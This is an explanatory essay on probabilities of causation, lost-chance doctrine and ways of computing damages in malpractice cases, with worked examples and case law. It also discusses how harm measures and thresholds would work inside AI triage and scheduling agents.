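Sometimes the evidence leaves a court with a range of probabilities that includes 50%. Dawid, Musio and Murtas sympathize with a judge who learns that the probability lies between 0.4 and 0.8, but they don't say how the judge should decide. The claimant has the burden of proof, so a judge who knows nothing more should probably reject the claim. Usually, though, the judge has more information. The range includes every probability that the statistics can't rule out, and medical knowledge may make one end much more likely than the other.

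### Narrowing the range

Records of what people did when they were free to choose can narrow the range, sometimes by a lot. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a painkiller. In a trial, 16 in a thousand patients died with the drug and 14 in a thousand died without it, so the usual formula gives a probability of necessity of 12.5%. Outside the trial, half of all patients took the drug. Two in a thousand users died, compared with 28 in a thousand non-users.

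Overall, 15 patients in a thousand died, of whom one had taken the drug and 14 had not. According to the trial, 14 in a thousand would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The drug could not affect the 14 non-users who died, so they account for all of those deaths. Without the drug, therefore, no user would have died, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

Tian and Pearl admit that they contrived the numbers, and a small change in them would remove the certainty. If the trial's death rate without the drug had been 14.5 in a thousand instead of 14, a difference few trials could measure, the lower limit would have fallen from 100% to 50%.

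The same method can help a defendant. Suppose clinicians normally decide who waits for a scan, and half of the patients wait. Of every 50 who wait, 10 live and 40 die, while 27 of every 50 with prompt scans live. The trial showed that 39 in every 100 patients would live if all scans were prompt. Since 27 of those 39 are in the prompt group, the other 12 must be among the 50 who waited. At most 12 of the 40 deaths were therefore avoidable. At least two were, because no more than 10 of those 12 patients could have lived despite waiting. The probability of necessity for a patient who waited and died is therefore between 5% and 30%. The hospital no longer needs monotonicity to show that the claim fails, but it must show that the man waited for the same sorts of reasons as the others.

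Researchers can partly predict how much such records would help. *Probabilities of Causation* (Li and Pearl, 2022) gives an invented example in which a trial alone shows that a vaccine protects between 5% and 52% of people. Adding records of people who chose for themselves whether to be vaccinated narrows the range to 33% to 41%. Li and Pearl also derive formulas for the average improvement, assuming that every observational result compatible with the trial is equally likely. Records help most when both success rates are near 50% and very little when they are near 0% or 100%.

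For the triage case, the formulas predict that records would raise the lower limit of 14% by about 10 points and reduce the upper limit of 39% by about 7 points. The first prediction is too high. If delay never helps, 14% is the true figure, and no accurate record can raise the lower limit above 14%. The equal-likelihood assumption gives a lot of weight to populations in which delay saves many people, which a cancer specialist would not do.

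Details about the patients can also improve the estimate. Dawid, Musio and Murtas describe a treatment that doubles the recovery rate from 18% to 36%, so it caused at least half of the recoveries among treated patients. Half of the people in the trial have a certain trait, and among them treatment raises the recovery rate from 12% to 60%. Among the rest, it lowers the rate from 24% to 12%. If a treated patient with the trait recovered, the probability that the treatment was responsible is at least 80%. For one without it, the data give no lower limit above zero. Even when nobody knows whether a patient had the trait, the lower limit rises from 50% to 67%, because the overall rates combined a group that the treatment helped with a group that it hurt.

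Knowing how a decision affects the outcome can reduce the upper limit. If delay lowers survival only by letting a tumour reach the next stage, the delay did not affect the survival of a patient whose tumour stayed at the same stage. In Dawid and colleagues' aspirin figures, information about such an intermediate step narrows the range from 60%–100% to 60%–76%. This kind of information never changes the lower limit.

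Researchers can express this kind of knowledge as a causal diagram, which shows which variables affect which others. Xie and Li (2026), in *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*, show how to use a diagram that is only partly known. A computer finds the lowest and highest probabilities of causation among all the populations that fit the data and the diagram. In simulations with one background variable, the average width of this range fell from 21 percentage points to 16. With six background variables, it fell from 40 to 32. An older method that used only the most informative variable narrowed it to 32.5, so most of the gain came from having one good background variable.

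*Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) extends the limits to decisions with more than two options or outcomes. In its invented example of three treatments for high blood pressure, between 51% and 59% of patients would do well on the first, badly on the second and moderately on the third. The best earlier formula gave a range of 43% to 59%, which was too wide to show whether these patients were a majority.

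An AI system can make confounding easier to deal with. Clinicians decide who waits based partly on things nobody writes down, such as how ill a patient looks. If software alone assigns the queue and the hospital keeps every referral, an auditor can compare patients on everything that influenced the choice. But consistent software sends identical referrals to the same queue, so there may be no similar patients in the other queue to compare. A hospital could solve this by introducing the system in stages or by assigning borderline referrals at random.

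### Which patients count as similar

The 39% and 25% are averages over a group of patients, which statisticians call the reference class, and the choice of group can decide a case. Suppose a quarter of the patients with these tumours have a slow-growing type, for which delay cuts the chance of survival from 80% to 40%. For everyone else, the chance falls from about 25% to 20%. The overall averages are still 39% and 25%. But if the man had the slow-growing type, the probability of necessity is at least 40/60, or 67%, and his family passes the ordinary test without relying on loss of chance.

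Gentry would require courts to use a rate that fits the claimant's own characteristics and medical history, and warns that averages can wrongly exclude whole classes of injury. The principle is sound, but it has no natural stopping point. Each added detail leaves fewer comparable patients, until only the claimant is left and no rate can be calculated. Each side will also look for the details that help its case. Even in a trial with a hundred patients in each group, sampling error alone means that if the measured loss is 14 percentage points, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 27. The range would be wider still for a narrow subgroup of those patients.

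The recorded features that define the chosen class must make the treated and untreated patients in the study comparable with each other, and the claimant comparable with both. They must also be detailed enough that an outsider would learn nothing more about the claimant from his treatment. Otherwise, an outsider who learns that Ann took an aspirin may infer that her headache was bad, while Ann already knew how bad it was. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg, who set these conditions, accept that they hold only in special circumstances and need detailed justification.

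An AI system can use hundreds of features to produce a separate estimate for every patient, but the estimate still depends on which features the developer included and how the model groups people who share them. Two models that fit past records equally well can produce quite different estimates of the same patient's chance.

The right reference class also depends on who is making the estimate. A triage system can use only what the referral contained, so a designer should judge it on the average loss for patients with such referrals. A court that knows from a later biopsy that the tumour was slow-growing should use that fact to decide how the delay affected the patient, but not to decide whether the hospital was careless.

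### Counting from the same day

Both chances must refer to the same patients from the same moment. The figures in *Gregg v. Scott* did not, as Lord Phillips complained.

Survival statistics have a less obvious version of this problem because they usually count from diagnosis. A patient whose cancer will kill him 64 months after his referral, whatever anyone does, counts as a five-year survivor if he is diagnosed promptly. If he is diagnosed six months later, he dies 58 months after diagnosis and counts as a death. The delay lowers the five-year survival rate even though it doesn't shorten his life. An estimate of lost chance should therefore count from a fixed date, such as the day of the referral.

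Another weakness of the figures in *Herskovits* is that they compare people diagnosed at stage 1 with people diagnosed at stage 2. Fast-growing tumours are more likely to have reached stage 2 by the time doctors find them, so part of the 14-point gap may reflect the type of tumour rather than the delay. Courts rarely have better evidence, since nobody can run a clinical trial of late diagnosis.

Under Massachusetts's model jury instruction, *Loss of Chance* (2022), jurors write down the patient's chance without the malpractice and the chance as a result of it, both as percentages. They must take both figures from expert witnesses, not their own knowledge, and those witnesses must rely on figures that doctors in the field have gathered, studied by scientific methods and come to accept. The instruction cites *Curreri v. Isihara* (2011), in which testimony that the tumour would have been smaller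 and easier to treat earlier was not enough, because it gave no probability of survival.

These jurors estimate p0 and p1 and don't need the probability of necessity, so they don't have to decide whether monotonicity holds. The requirement of accepted data may be harder to meet for a new AI system. A hospital's own logs might be the best evidence of how its patients fared, but until other specialists have examined them, a judge could reasonably doubt that the medical community accepts them.

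### Running the decision again

Part of the counterfactual question is easy to answer when software made the decision. The screening tool in the earlier example misses 30 of every 100 early cancers, and a careful threshold would have caught 10 of those 30. From these averages alone, the probability that the careless threshold caused a particular miss is one third.

The hospital can do better by running the patient's scan through the same version of the tool at the careful threshold. If the tool now flags the scan, the threshold caused the miss; otherwise, the threshold made no difference to this patient. Monotonicity holds because lowering a threshold never removes a flag. It might not hold for a retrained model, which might miss some cancers that the old one found, but the hospital could still run each scan through both models.

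Such a test requires the hospital to keep the scan, the settings and the exact version of the software. If a system chooses its outputs partly at random, repeated runs give only a probability unless the developer has also stored the random numbers.

Rerunning the tool shows only what the tool would have done. A radiologist might still have dismissed the flag. Whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient depends on his body, and nobody can rerun his illness from the day of the scan. For that question, the court must still rely on survival rates, which limit what it can conclude.

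### The harm an agent expected

An auditor may also want to know how much harm an AI agent expected from its own decision. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an agent that chooses whichever option its internal causal model rates best, and works out what an observer can infer about that model from the agent's choices and their results. The paper mainly assumes that the model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision. A grounded triage agent's model would give survival rates of 39% with a prompt scan and 25% with a late one, but the agent's behaviour would not reveal how many patients in the model live only with a prompt scan. The agent's estimate of the harm from a late scan could therefore be anywhere from 14% to 39%, the same range that a statistician would get from a trial.

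This range follows from the paper's definition of harm, but the formula printed in the theorem would give 0% to 25%. That is the range for the share of patients who would live whichever scan they had. It cannot be right for harm, because a decision that reduces survivors from 39 to 25 in a hundred must harm at least 14 people.

An auditor can use the corrected lower limit. If a grounded agent put the man in the routine queue, its model implied an expected harm of at least 14%, and its developer could not claim that it implied none. If the agent's predictions are only roughly correct, the range widens. An auditor can learn even less about fairness from an agent's behaviour. The paper defines fairness by how a person would have fared as a member of another group, and any behaviour is compatible with a model that shows no unfairness.

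An agent that penalises harm would reveal more through its refusals. If an agent with harm aversion λ rejects an option that would raise expected utility over the default, it must estimate the harm to be at least that gain divided by λ. In Dawid and Senn's example, treatment raised the recovery rate by 28 percentage points, so an agent with λ = 2 that withheld the treatment would have to expect it to harm at least 14% of patients.

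## Turning the probabilities into an amount of harm

If a court accepts that the man in the routine queue faced a 61% risk of death with a prompt scan and a 75% risk with the late one, it still has to decide how much his family should get. It starts from full damages, the amount the hospital would owe if it had clearly caused his death. There are three rules for turning the two risks into a share of that amount.

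Under the all-or-nothing rule, the defendant pays full damages if the delay more likely than not caused the death, and nothing otherwise. The subtraction method sets damages at a fraction of the full amount equal to C − B, the rise in the risk of death. The ratio method uses the fraction (C − B)/C, which under monotonicity is the probability that the delay caused the death, given that he died.

| Risk of death under the baseline and after the mistake | All or nothing | Subtraction | Ratio |
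|---|---|---|---|
| 61% and 75% (the man in the routine queue) | 0 | 14% | 18.7% |
| 30% and 45% | 0 | 15% | 33.3% |
| 60% and 100% (Joseph King's heart patient) | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 10% and 35% | 100% | 25% | 71.4% |

Simons uses the second row to show how much the choice of method can change the damages. A doctor carelessly misses a cancer, the patient's risk of death rises from 30% to 45%, and the patient dies. If full damages are $1 million, the family gets nothing under the first rule, $150,000 by subtraction and $333,333 by the ratio method.

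The ratio award equals the subtraction award divided by the total risk, C. The two are the same when the mistake makes death certain, and they differ most when death remains unlikely. If carelessness raises a risk from 3% to 4%, the award is 1% of full damages under subtraction and 25% under the ratio method.

In the last row, the mistake more than triples the risk, so the family can win full damages under the ordinary rule. Subtraction would cut the award to a quarter of that. Courts that use subtraction avoid this result by applying it only when a claim fails under the ordinary rule.

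### The five steps in Matsuyama

When American courts specify a method for partial damages, they nearly always choose subtraction. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, the stomach cancer case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court set out five steps:

1. Calculate full damages for the death.
2. Find the patient's chance of survival immediately before the malpractice.
3. Find the chance of survival that the malpractice left him.
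4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.
5. Multiply full damages by the difference.

In the court's example, full damages are $600,000 and malpractice cuts the chance of survival from 45% to 15%. The family receives 30% of the full damages, or $180,000. The ratio method would give them 30/85 of that $600,000, or about $212,000.

The court upheld an award of $328,125, which was the full $875,000 multiplied by Matsuyama's 37.5% chance before the negligence. This calculation did not follow the five steps. The trial judge had never asked the jurors what chance Matsuyama had after the negligence, so the calculation treated that chance as zero. According to the testimony, it was between zero and 5%. At 5%, the five steps would have produced $284,375, and the ratio method about $299,000. The court agreed that the judge should have asked, but it let the award stand because the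 defendants had not objected to the omission at trial.

Pressman describes an uncommon approach that would do the same thing deliberately. It subtracts the background risk from 100%, on the grounds that the bad outcome did happen. The family in the triage case would get 39%, about twice the ratio figure. That would be right only if survival were pure chance, which is a poor description of cancer.

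The first step can affect the result as much as the percentages do. An economist testified that Matsuyama would have worked another 17.7 years and lived another 28, contributing $623,460 to his household in earnings and services. The economist did not estimate what he would have contributed if he had survived the cancer for a while and then died early. But the 37.5% was a chance of surviving five years. Multiplying $623,460 by 37.5% treats everyone who survives five years as if he will live to 75, and gives no value to extra time for those who die within five years.

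An Indiana court avoided this by measuring the loss in years of life expectancy. The formal definition of counterfactual harm can do the same, because its utility function can take values other than 1 for survival and 0 for death. If utility is years of life, a delay that shortens a man's remaining life from three years to one counts as harm, even though he would have died within five years anyway.

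The discount applies only to harm whose cause remains uncertain. If a late diagnosis means that a woman needs her whole breast removed instead of just a lump, the doctor owes full damages for the larger operation, because the delay probably caused it.

### Before the draw and after it

Simons and the legal scholar Robert Rhee think the subtraction uses probabilities from the wrong date. The 14% is based on the man's prospects when the hospital made its mistake and he might still have survived. Causation concerns what the negligence actually did, so in their view the court should use everything it has learned since, including that he died.

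A lottery shows why both figures make sense. A man holds 39 of the 100 tickets in a draw, and someone carelessly destroys 14 of his tickets. Before the draw, he has lost 14% of the value of the prize. If the draw takes place and none of his remaining 25 tickets wins, the winning number must be one of the other 75. Of those, 14 were on the destroyed tickets, so the probability that he would have won without the carelessness is 14/75, or 18.7%.

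The best defence of subtraction is that the injury is the loss of the tickets. Their value depended on what anyone could know when he lost them, and the result of the draw does not change how many he lost. Pressman quotes a 2024 draft from the American Law Institute that adopts subtraction "because that conforms to how the courts have understood the injury". The draft takes no position on whether Rhee and Simons have the better argument. It treats the disagreement as one about what the defendant is liable for, which then determines the arithmetic.

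Simons replies that even if the lost chance is the injury, only patients who died have lost one, so the court should leave out the survivors. This is not convincing, because a man who wins with one of his remaining tickets has still lost the other 14. The stronger objection is that most courts value the loss as if the outcome were unknown, but then use the outcome to decide who can claim, paying only the families of patients who died.

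Courts may never have chosen this combination deliberately. In King's best-known example, a doctor destroyed a heart patient's entire 40% chance, and in such cases the two methods agree. The concurring opinion in *Herskovits* relied on King's article even though the patient's chance had only shrunk. Simons found no decision that compares the methods, though one dissenting judge in Minnesota used the ratio calculation without naming it. He is confident that most courts would switch if they noticed the difference. That may be optimistic, since the drafters at the American Law Institute noticed it and kept subtraction.

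Subtraction is still right when a court allows a claim before the outcome is known. It is also right when a patient dies of something else before anyone can tell whether the treatment has worked. A cancer patient's death in a car crash, for example, provides no evidence about the cancer. But if doctors know by the time of trial that the cancer is incurable, the ratio method applies even if the patient is still alive.

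### The same two numbers in the formal definition

Under monotonicity, the two methods match the two values of counterfactual harm for the late scan. The subtraction figure is the expected harm before the outcome, and the ratio figure is the harm once the man has died. The subtraction figure equals the ratio figure multiplied by the 75% chance of death, so a court that awards 14% of full damages only if the patient dies applies that discount twice. On the day of the decision, the patient's expected award is 0.75 × 14%, or 10.5% of full damages, although the expected harm is 14%. In the case where the risk rose from 30% to 45%, the expected award is under 7%, less than half the expected harm of 15%.

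The formal definition shows that the amount paid has to match the event that triggers payment, though it does not settle whether the injury is the death or the lost chance. The amount is 14% if everyone who had the late scan is paid, or 18.7% if only those who died are paid. Courts have mismatched the amount and the event for decades, and this calculation can correct that mistake.

The match depends on monotonicity, which here means that the delay saved no one. If the delay also saved some patients, both values of counterfactual harm would be higher, but the legal formulas would still give 14% and 18.7%, because they use only the two survival rates. If a hospital knew that a careless choice between two active drugs had killed some patients and saved others, neither formula would show how many patients the choice had killed.

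### The case for a threshold

Before choosing a fraction to pay, a court might ask whether to pay one at all. In *Fennell v. Southern Maryland Hospital Center* (1990), a Maryland court objected that proportional recovery gets every case wrong. Among the 75 families whose relatives died after a late scan, 14 deserve full damages and 61 deserve nothing. Paying each family 18.7% of full damages would therefore give all 75 the wrong amount, while paying none of them would do so for only 14.

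The argument still works if we measure the size of the errors. Refusing everyone leaves 14 families short by a full award each, for a total error of 14 awards. Under the ratio method, the overpayments to 61 families and the underpayments to 14 add up to about 23 awards.

Proportional recovery does better if large errors count disproportionately. Squaring each error makes a family left with nothing count for much more than several families slightly overpaid. The total squared error is 14 for refusing everyone and 11.4 for the ratio method. This is because the all-or-nothing rule in effect awards the median, which minimises the total size of errors, while the ratio method awards the mean, which minimises the total of their squares.

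Rhee also counts as an error any amount by which a defendant pays less than the harm it caused. On that measure, refusing everyone scores 28 and the ratio method still scores about 23. Simons questions whether underpayment and mistakes among the claimants should have equal weight, since he thinks underpayment matters most for efficiency and mistakes among the claimants are more a matter of fairness. Whether the all-or-nothing rule makes the fewest errors therefore depends on which errors matter most.

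The all-or-nothing rule also makes disputes easier to resolve. If the experts on both sides put the probability of causation between 10% and 40%, a court can reject the claim without deciding whose estimate is right. Under proportional recovery, each percentage point of an $875,000 loss is worth $8,750, so both sides have a reason to keep arguing.

### What happens near 50%

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court thought the rule's flaws outweighed these advantages. If a doctor destroys a 51% chance of survival, the family recovers full damages, but if the chance was 49%, it recovers nothing, even though experts can easily disagree by two points. The court also thought the rule fails to deter careless treatment of the very ill. A Kansas court had gone further, writing that the rule "declares open season on critically ill or injured persons".

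Another argument is that a defendant who made it impossible to know what would have happened should not benefit from the uncertainty. Simons finds this less persuasive, because the patient's disease contributed to the uncertainty too. English, French and German law usually accept the argument only when the defendant's fault, such as destroying evidence, was worse than ordinary carelessness.

Proportional recovery as American courts practise it does not remove the jump in damages at 50%. Suppose a patient's background risk is 30%. If a mistake raises it to 59%, the family narrowly fails the ordinary test and gets 29% of full damages under the subtraction method. If the mistake raises the risk to 61%, the family gets 100%. Under the ratio method, the jump is smaller but still large, from 49% to 100%.

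Courts sometimes misclassify claims as lost-chance claims. In *Cohan v. Medical Imaging Consultants* (Nebraska, 2017), experts testified that a late diagnosis had raised a woman's risk of recurrent cancer from 30% to 75%. If the cancer came back, the probability that the delay was responsible would be 45/75, or 60%, which is more likely than not. The court nevertheless treated the claim as one for a lost chance, which Nebraska does not recognise, and rejected it. The court had another reason for caution, since the cancer had not returned.

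American courts can find causation without the near-certainty that Sarvet and Stensrud read into American law. In *McBride v. United States* (1972), an expert testified that treating heart patients outside hospital raised their death rate from 15% to between 30% and 35%. About two thirds of patients would therefore have survived even outside hospital, and 15% would have died even in hospital. A federal appeals court still held that this testimony could prove causation. If the death rate outside hospital was 35%, the probability that the negligence caused the death is 57%, which meets the more-likely-than-not standard, though at a death rate of 30% the probability is exactly half and falls just short.

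Jurors who know about a threshold might adjust their findings to reach the result they want. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related worry with 199 American participants acting as mock jurors. Each participant read two stories about harm involving generative AI and divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the system and the person who used it. Some then learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that denies compensation to victims who bear at least half the fault. A live calculator showed them what their percentages meant in dollars.

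The participants rarely moved anyone across the threshold. Those who did tended to justify the change with a new argument or factual assumption, without mentioning the rule or the money. This is mildly reassuring about thresholds, but the percentages were shares of fault among several parties, not probabilities of causation. The participants had also chosen their figures before they heard the rule, which may have made them reluctant to change them. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of real juries with a contrary result. In states where a victim with more than half the fault gets nothing, juries were less likely to assign the victim that much, although other differences between the states could explain this.

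### Objections to paying a fraction

The most common complaint about proportional recovery is that it pays people the defendant did not harm and underpays those it did. Both criticisms are correct, since 61 of the 75 families receive money for deaths that prompt care would not have prevented, and the other 14 receive less than a fifth of what they lost.

Simons answers that a court should accept this only when nobody can tell the two groups apart. If a genetic test showed that prompt treatment would have cured a particular patient, his family should get full damages, and if it showed that nothing could have saved him, they should get nothing. Under the ordinary rule, courts also compensate the wrong people whenever they rely on statistics. If a mistake raises the risk of death from 25% to 58%, every bereaved family can claim full damages, including the 25 out of every 58 whose relatives would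 have died anyway.

If courts awarded full damages for every lost chance, nobody would be underpaid, but the hospital with the late diagnoses would pay for 75 deaths when it had caused 14. An American appeals court did something like this in *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), where a ship's captain did not search for a crew member who had gone overboard. Nobody had seen the man for more than five hours before the crew noticed he was missing, and Simons guesses that a search had no more than a 5% or 10% chance of success. Full damages may be a reasonable response to a captain who refuses even to look.

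Cost is a more serious problem. Simons warns that allowing partial damages wherever causation is uncertain would be "a cure worse than the disease", because courts would have to hold expensive inquiries into probabilities that nobody can estimate reliably. Pressman replies that a court already needs much of this evidence to decide whether a probability exceeds 50%, and that judges can reject unreliable figures case by case. The reply is only partly right, because showing that a probability is below 50% takes much less evidence than showing that it is 19% and not 30%.

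Uncertainty in the evidence matters especially when the risks are small. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1986), a contraceptive device raised the risk of pelvic disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. The claimant got nothing. The ratio method would have given her between 23% and 47% of full damages, so a difference of less than two percentage points in the estimated risk would have doubled her award. Simons does not think it absurd to compensate people for small increases in risk, but accepts that courts may refuse when the figures are this uncertain.

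Malpractice insurance would presumably cost more too, since insurers would have to pay claims that now fail. But to the extent that those payments match deaths caused by careless treatment, the higher premiums would reflect losses that bereaved families already bear. Money spent on extra experts and longer trials compensates nobody, so that expense is a better reason than higher premiums to limit proportional recovery to mistakes for which good statistics already exist.

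### Partial damages above 50%

If a claimant with a 40% probability of causation should receive 40% of full damages, it is hard to see why one with a 60% probability should receive 100%. Pressman proposes using the ratio method to award partial damages in every kind of tort case, whether the probability is above or below 50%. In *Manko v. United States* (1986), a swine flu vaccine made a rare nerve disorder about 3.4 times as likely, and the claimant recovered full damages. Under the proposal, he would have received about 71%.

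Defendants currently pay too much in such cases, since some of the people they compensate would have suffered the same harm anyway. Simons agrees that treating both sides alike would bring payments closer to the harm defendants cause, but thinks it may depart too far from the ordinary rule for courts to accept. Pressman, however, reads *Scafidi v. Seiler*, a 1990 New Jersey decision, as treating both sides alike for malpractice patients who were already ill. In a Missouri case where negligence cut a patient's chance of survival from 60% to 3%, the trial judge apparently reduced the award to 57% of full damages, which is the figure subtraction gives. The ratio method would have given 59%.

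The proposal is most attractive where statistics are the only evidence. If courts applied it to every claim, almost everyone who now wins would recover less, since few claimants can prove causation with certainty. A pedestrian who shows a 90% probability that a speeding driver caused her injury would lose a tenth of her damages, and the driver's lawyers would have a reason to argue about every remaining doubt. Pressman would let courts treat some probabilities as effectively zero or one unless a party produces evidence to the contrary. That would prevent many pointless disputes, but it would reintroduce thresholds near zero and one.

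### Thresholds inside an AI agent

Copying the 50% threshold into an AI agent's objective would be much more dangerous than using it in court. Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent minimises costs, and its developer adds a penalty only for decisions that would more likely than not cause a patient's death. One patient has a 45% chance of survival with prompt treatment and none without it. If the agent cancels the treatment, he will die, and the probability that the cancellation killed him is 45%. This is below the threshold, so the penalty is zero and the agent would cancel the treatment to save a few dollars.

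Doctors have professional and personal reasons to be careful even when they cannot be sued, which is one reason to doubt that the legal threshold makes them much more careless. This agent's only reason to be careful comes from its objective. If the objective also rewarded survival directly, the agent would have some reason to treat the patient, but the harm penalty would still add nothing to it.

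The threshold also fails when an agent acts in stages. For example, a patient might have a 10% risk of death, which rises to 19%, 36%, 68% and then 100% as the agent postpones his treatment four times. If the agent compares each delay with the situation just before it, the probability of causation is never above 48%, so the agent is never penalized. Yet together the delays have destroyed a 90% chance of survival. The increases in risk, by contrast, are 9, 17, 32 and 32 percentage points, which add up to 90. An agent that has to choose before the outcome is known should therefore count expected harm, measured as the increase in risk, however small it is.

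Courts do not use a 50% threshold to decide how a doctor should have acted, either. In an example from Simons, a treatment raises the chance of survival by only 1% and carries a substantial risk of a fatal heart attack, so a doctor who withholds it is probably not negligent. If a treatment with the same small benefit were free and had no side effects, withholding it would be much harder to defend.

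A designer might instead make an agent refuse any action whose estimated probability of harm is above a low limit, such as 5%. If harm means a bad outcome, the agent must refuse to book either scan for the man with the cough, because his risk of death is 61% even with the prompt one. If harm means added risk compared with a prompt scan, the agent refuses only the late scan.

If harm means leaving someone worse off than they would have been untreated, a limit on harm can block very good treatments. The harsher of the two treatments in the earlier example raises survival from 50% to 80% but kills 10% of patients who would have lived without it. Under a 5% limit, the agent would refuse it even if no other treatment existed. An agent that subtracts a penalty for harm can weigh those deaths against the lives saved. With only a limit, the agent could also impose a 4% risk of death for a trivial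 benefit, unless its objective also penalized expected harm.

The designer must also decide what the agent should do when the data give only a range for the probability of harm. In court, the claimant has the burden of proof, so uncertainty tends to favour the defendant. A rule meant to prevent harm could reasonably reverse this and use the highest probability in the range. But that caution can also lead to deaths. In Dawid and Senn's example, the treatment might have harmed from 0% to 21% of patients. An agent that applied a 5% limit to the top of that range would refuse the treatment, even though it more than doubled the recovery rate.

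## Adding up harm over many decisions

Suppose the triage system makes the same mistake with 1,000 patients like the man in the routine queue, and 750 of them die after their late scans. If delay never helps anyone, 610 would have died anyway, so the delay kills the other 140, but nobody can tell which patients those are. For each death, the probability that the delay caused it is still 19%, as it was with only one patient.

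The number of victims is much less uncertain than their identity. It could differ from 140 by chance, but 95% of the time it would lie between about 119 and 161. The probability that the delay killed nobody is 81% when there is a single death, but practically zero when there are 750.

We can therefore test a rule for damages by comparing what the hospital pays with the number of deaths it caused. In units of one full award, the totals are:

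| Rule | Share paid for each death | Total for 750 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Full damages for every death | 100% | 750 |
| Subtraction | 14% | 105 |
| Ratio | 18.7% | 140 |

Only the ratio method makes the hospital pay for as many deaths as it caused. *Compensating for the loss of a chance* (Stern and Kadane, 2014) lists another formula, which divides the lost chance by the patient's original chance. In the triage case this gives 14/39, or 36%, so the hospital would pay 269 awards, nearly twice the number of deaths it caused.

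These totals affect how much a hospital will spend to prevent the error. Suppose fixing the software costs as much as 120 full awards. A hospital that cared only about money would fix it under the ratio method, where the error would cost 140 awards, but not under subtraction, where it would cost 105. If the hospital owed full damages for every death, it would spend up to 750 awards to save 140 people. The economist Schweizer (2008) proposes damages equal to the average loss among cases that look the same to the court, and shows that they compensate victims fully and give efficient incentives to take care. Here the court sees a death after a late scan, and the average loss in such cases is 14/75 of a full award.

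### What large numbers leave uncertain

Including more patients reduces the effect of chance, but it does not correct a wrong survival rate. If the late scan lowered survival by 10 percentage points instead of 14, it caused about 100 deaths. The estimate of 140 would then be 40% too high, and including more patients would not reduce that percentage. The count also depends on monotonicity, the assumption that delay never saves a patient. The two survival rates imply 140 fewer survivors either way, but if delay saves some patients, it must kill more than 140 others, possibly as many as 390.

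Harm from small risks is especially hard to count. In *Baylie v. Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago* (2007), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, imagined two groups of 100,000 people. In the group exposed to high doses of X-rays, 20,000 develop cancer, compared with 19,500 in the unexposed group. Radiation would account for only 500 of the 20,000 cancers, or 2.5%, so no patient could win a case on statistics alone. The court added that the gap might be due to chance. If these were the only data, the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from about 150 to 850. Paying each of the 20,000 patients 2.5% of full damages would add up to 500 full awards, which could be more than three times the actual harm or well short of it.

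### Wrongs that recur

Levmore's *Probabilistic Recoveries, Restitution, and Recurring Wrongs* (1990) and Farber's *Recurring Misses* (1990) appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Legal Studies*, and both address repeated wrongs. Pressman cites both articles on the barrier that the preponderance standard creates for a whole category of claimants, and counts Levmore and Farber among the supporters of partial damages for lost chances.

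A court that follows the preponderance standard will sometimes wrongly favour the claimant and sometimes the defendant when the probability that the defendant caused the harm varies between cases. But if that probability is 19% in every case, every claim fails, so all the court's mistakes favour the hospital.

In *Carmel Haifa Hospital v. Malul* (2010), the Israeli Supreme Court considered whether this justifies an exception to the ordinary rule. Eden Malul was born prematurely, by Caesarean section, with disabilities. The hospital had carelessly delayed the operation by 45 minutes, according to *The Problem of Uncertain Factual Causation in Israeli Tort Law* (2015), and nobody could tell whether the delay or the premature birth had caused her disabilities. The trial court awarded 40% of full damages, and a panel of three Supreme Court judges reduced the award to 20%. Nine judges then reheard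 the case and held, by five votes to four, that a claimant in her position had to meet the ordinary standard.

Deputy President Rivlin, who wrote the main opinion, would allow partial damages only where there is a wrongdoer, a group of victims, a shared and repeated risk, and a "recurring distortion", meaning the ordinary rule would favour the same side in every case. He gave a careless medical policy as one example. A triage system that repeats an error would also fit his test well. Eden Malul's case did not meet it, though Rivlin proposed leaving her award in place for practical reasons.

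Rivlin accepted that partial damages would overpay some members of the group and underpay others, but the hospital's total liability would equal the harm it had done. He called this corrective justice "in the aggregative sense". Corrective justice is the idea that wrongdoers should compensate for the losses they cause. Davis (2014), in *Classwide Recoveries*, makes a similar case for class actions, in which one lawsuit covers a whole group. A classwide award can match the defendant's liability to the harm it caused even when nobody can identify the members it injured.

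Rivlin insisted that his exception should also apply above 50%, so that defendants could use it too. The slow-growing tumours in the earlier example show why. Suppose 250 of the 1,000 patients have them, and delay cuts their chance of survival from 80% to 40%. Of these patients, 150 die, 100 of them because of the delay, so all 150 families can prove their cases and collect full damages. Among the other 750 patients, 600 die, 40 of them because of the delay. If a court awarded proportional damages only to the families who fail the ordinary test, the hospital would pay 150 full awards to the first group and the equivalent of 40 to the second, a total of 190 for the 140 deaths the delay caused. Proportional damages for both groups would bring the total back to 140.

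Justice Naor, who dissented, thought partial damages should be available to a single claimant. She asked how injured people could prove anything about a group of other victims they might not know existed. She also pointed out that a claim against one doctor can become part of a group of claims if the patient sues the hospital instead. She thought it unjust for an innocent claimant who has proved carelessness to bear the entire loss just because medicine cannot explain it.

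A hospital's logs would make the group easier to find, if the claimant could get them. Naor's complaint about the arbitrary line is harder to answer. With 20 late scans, there is already a 95% probability that the delay killed at least one patient, and nothing special happens at the twentieth. Still, the number of errors affects how accurate the payments are. A hospital that repeats the same error 1,000 times will pay roughly what it owes. A hospital that has made one mistake and pays 20% of full damages has paid the wrong amount, since it caused either all of the injury or none of it. Naor replied that justice could be achieved over many separate cases. That works for all hospitals taken together, but any one hospital with few errors might still pay far too much or too little.

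### Many applicants for one place

Each of the 140 patients could have lived without anyone else dying. But when people compete for a single job, at most one of the unsuccessful applicants could have got it, so paying each of them in full would compensate for the same job several times.

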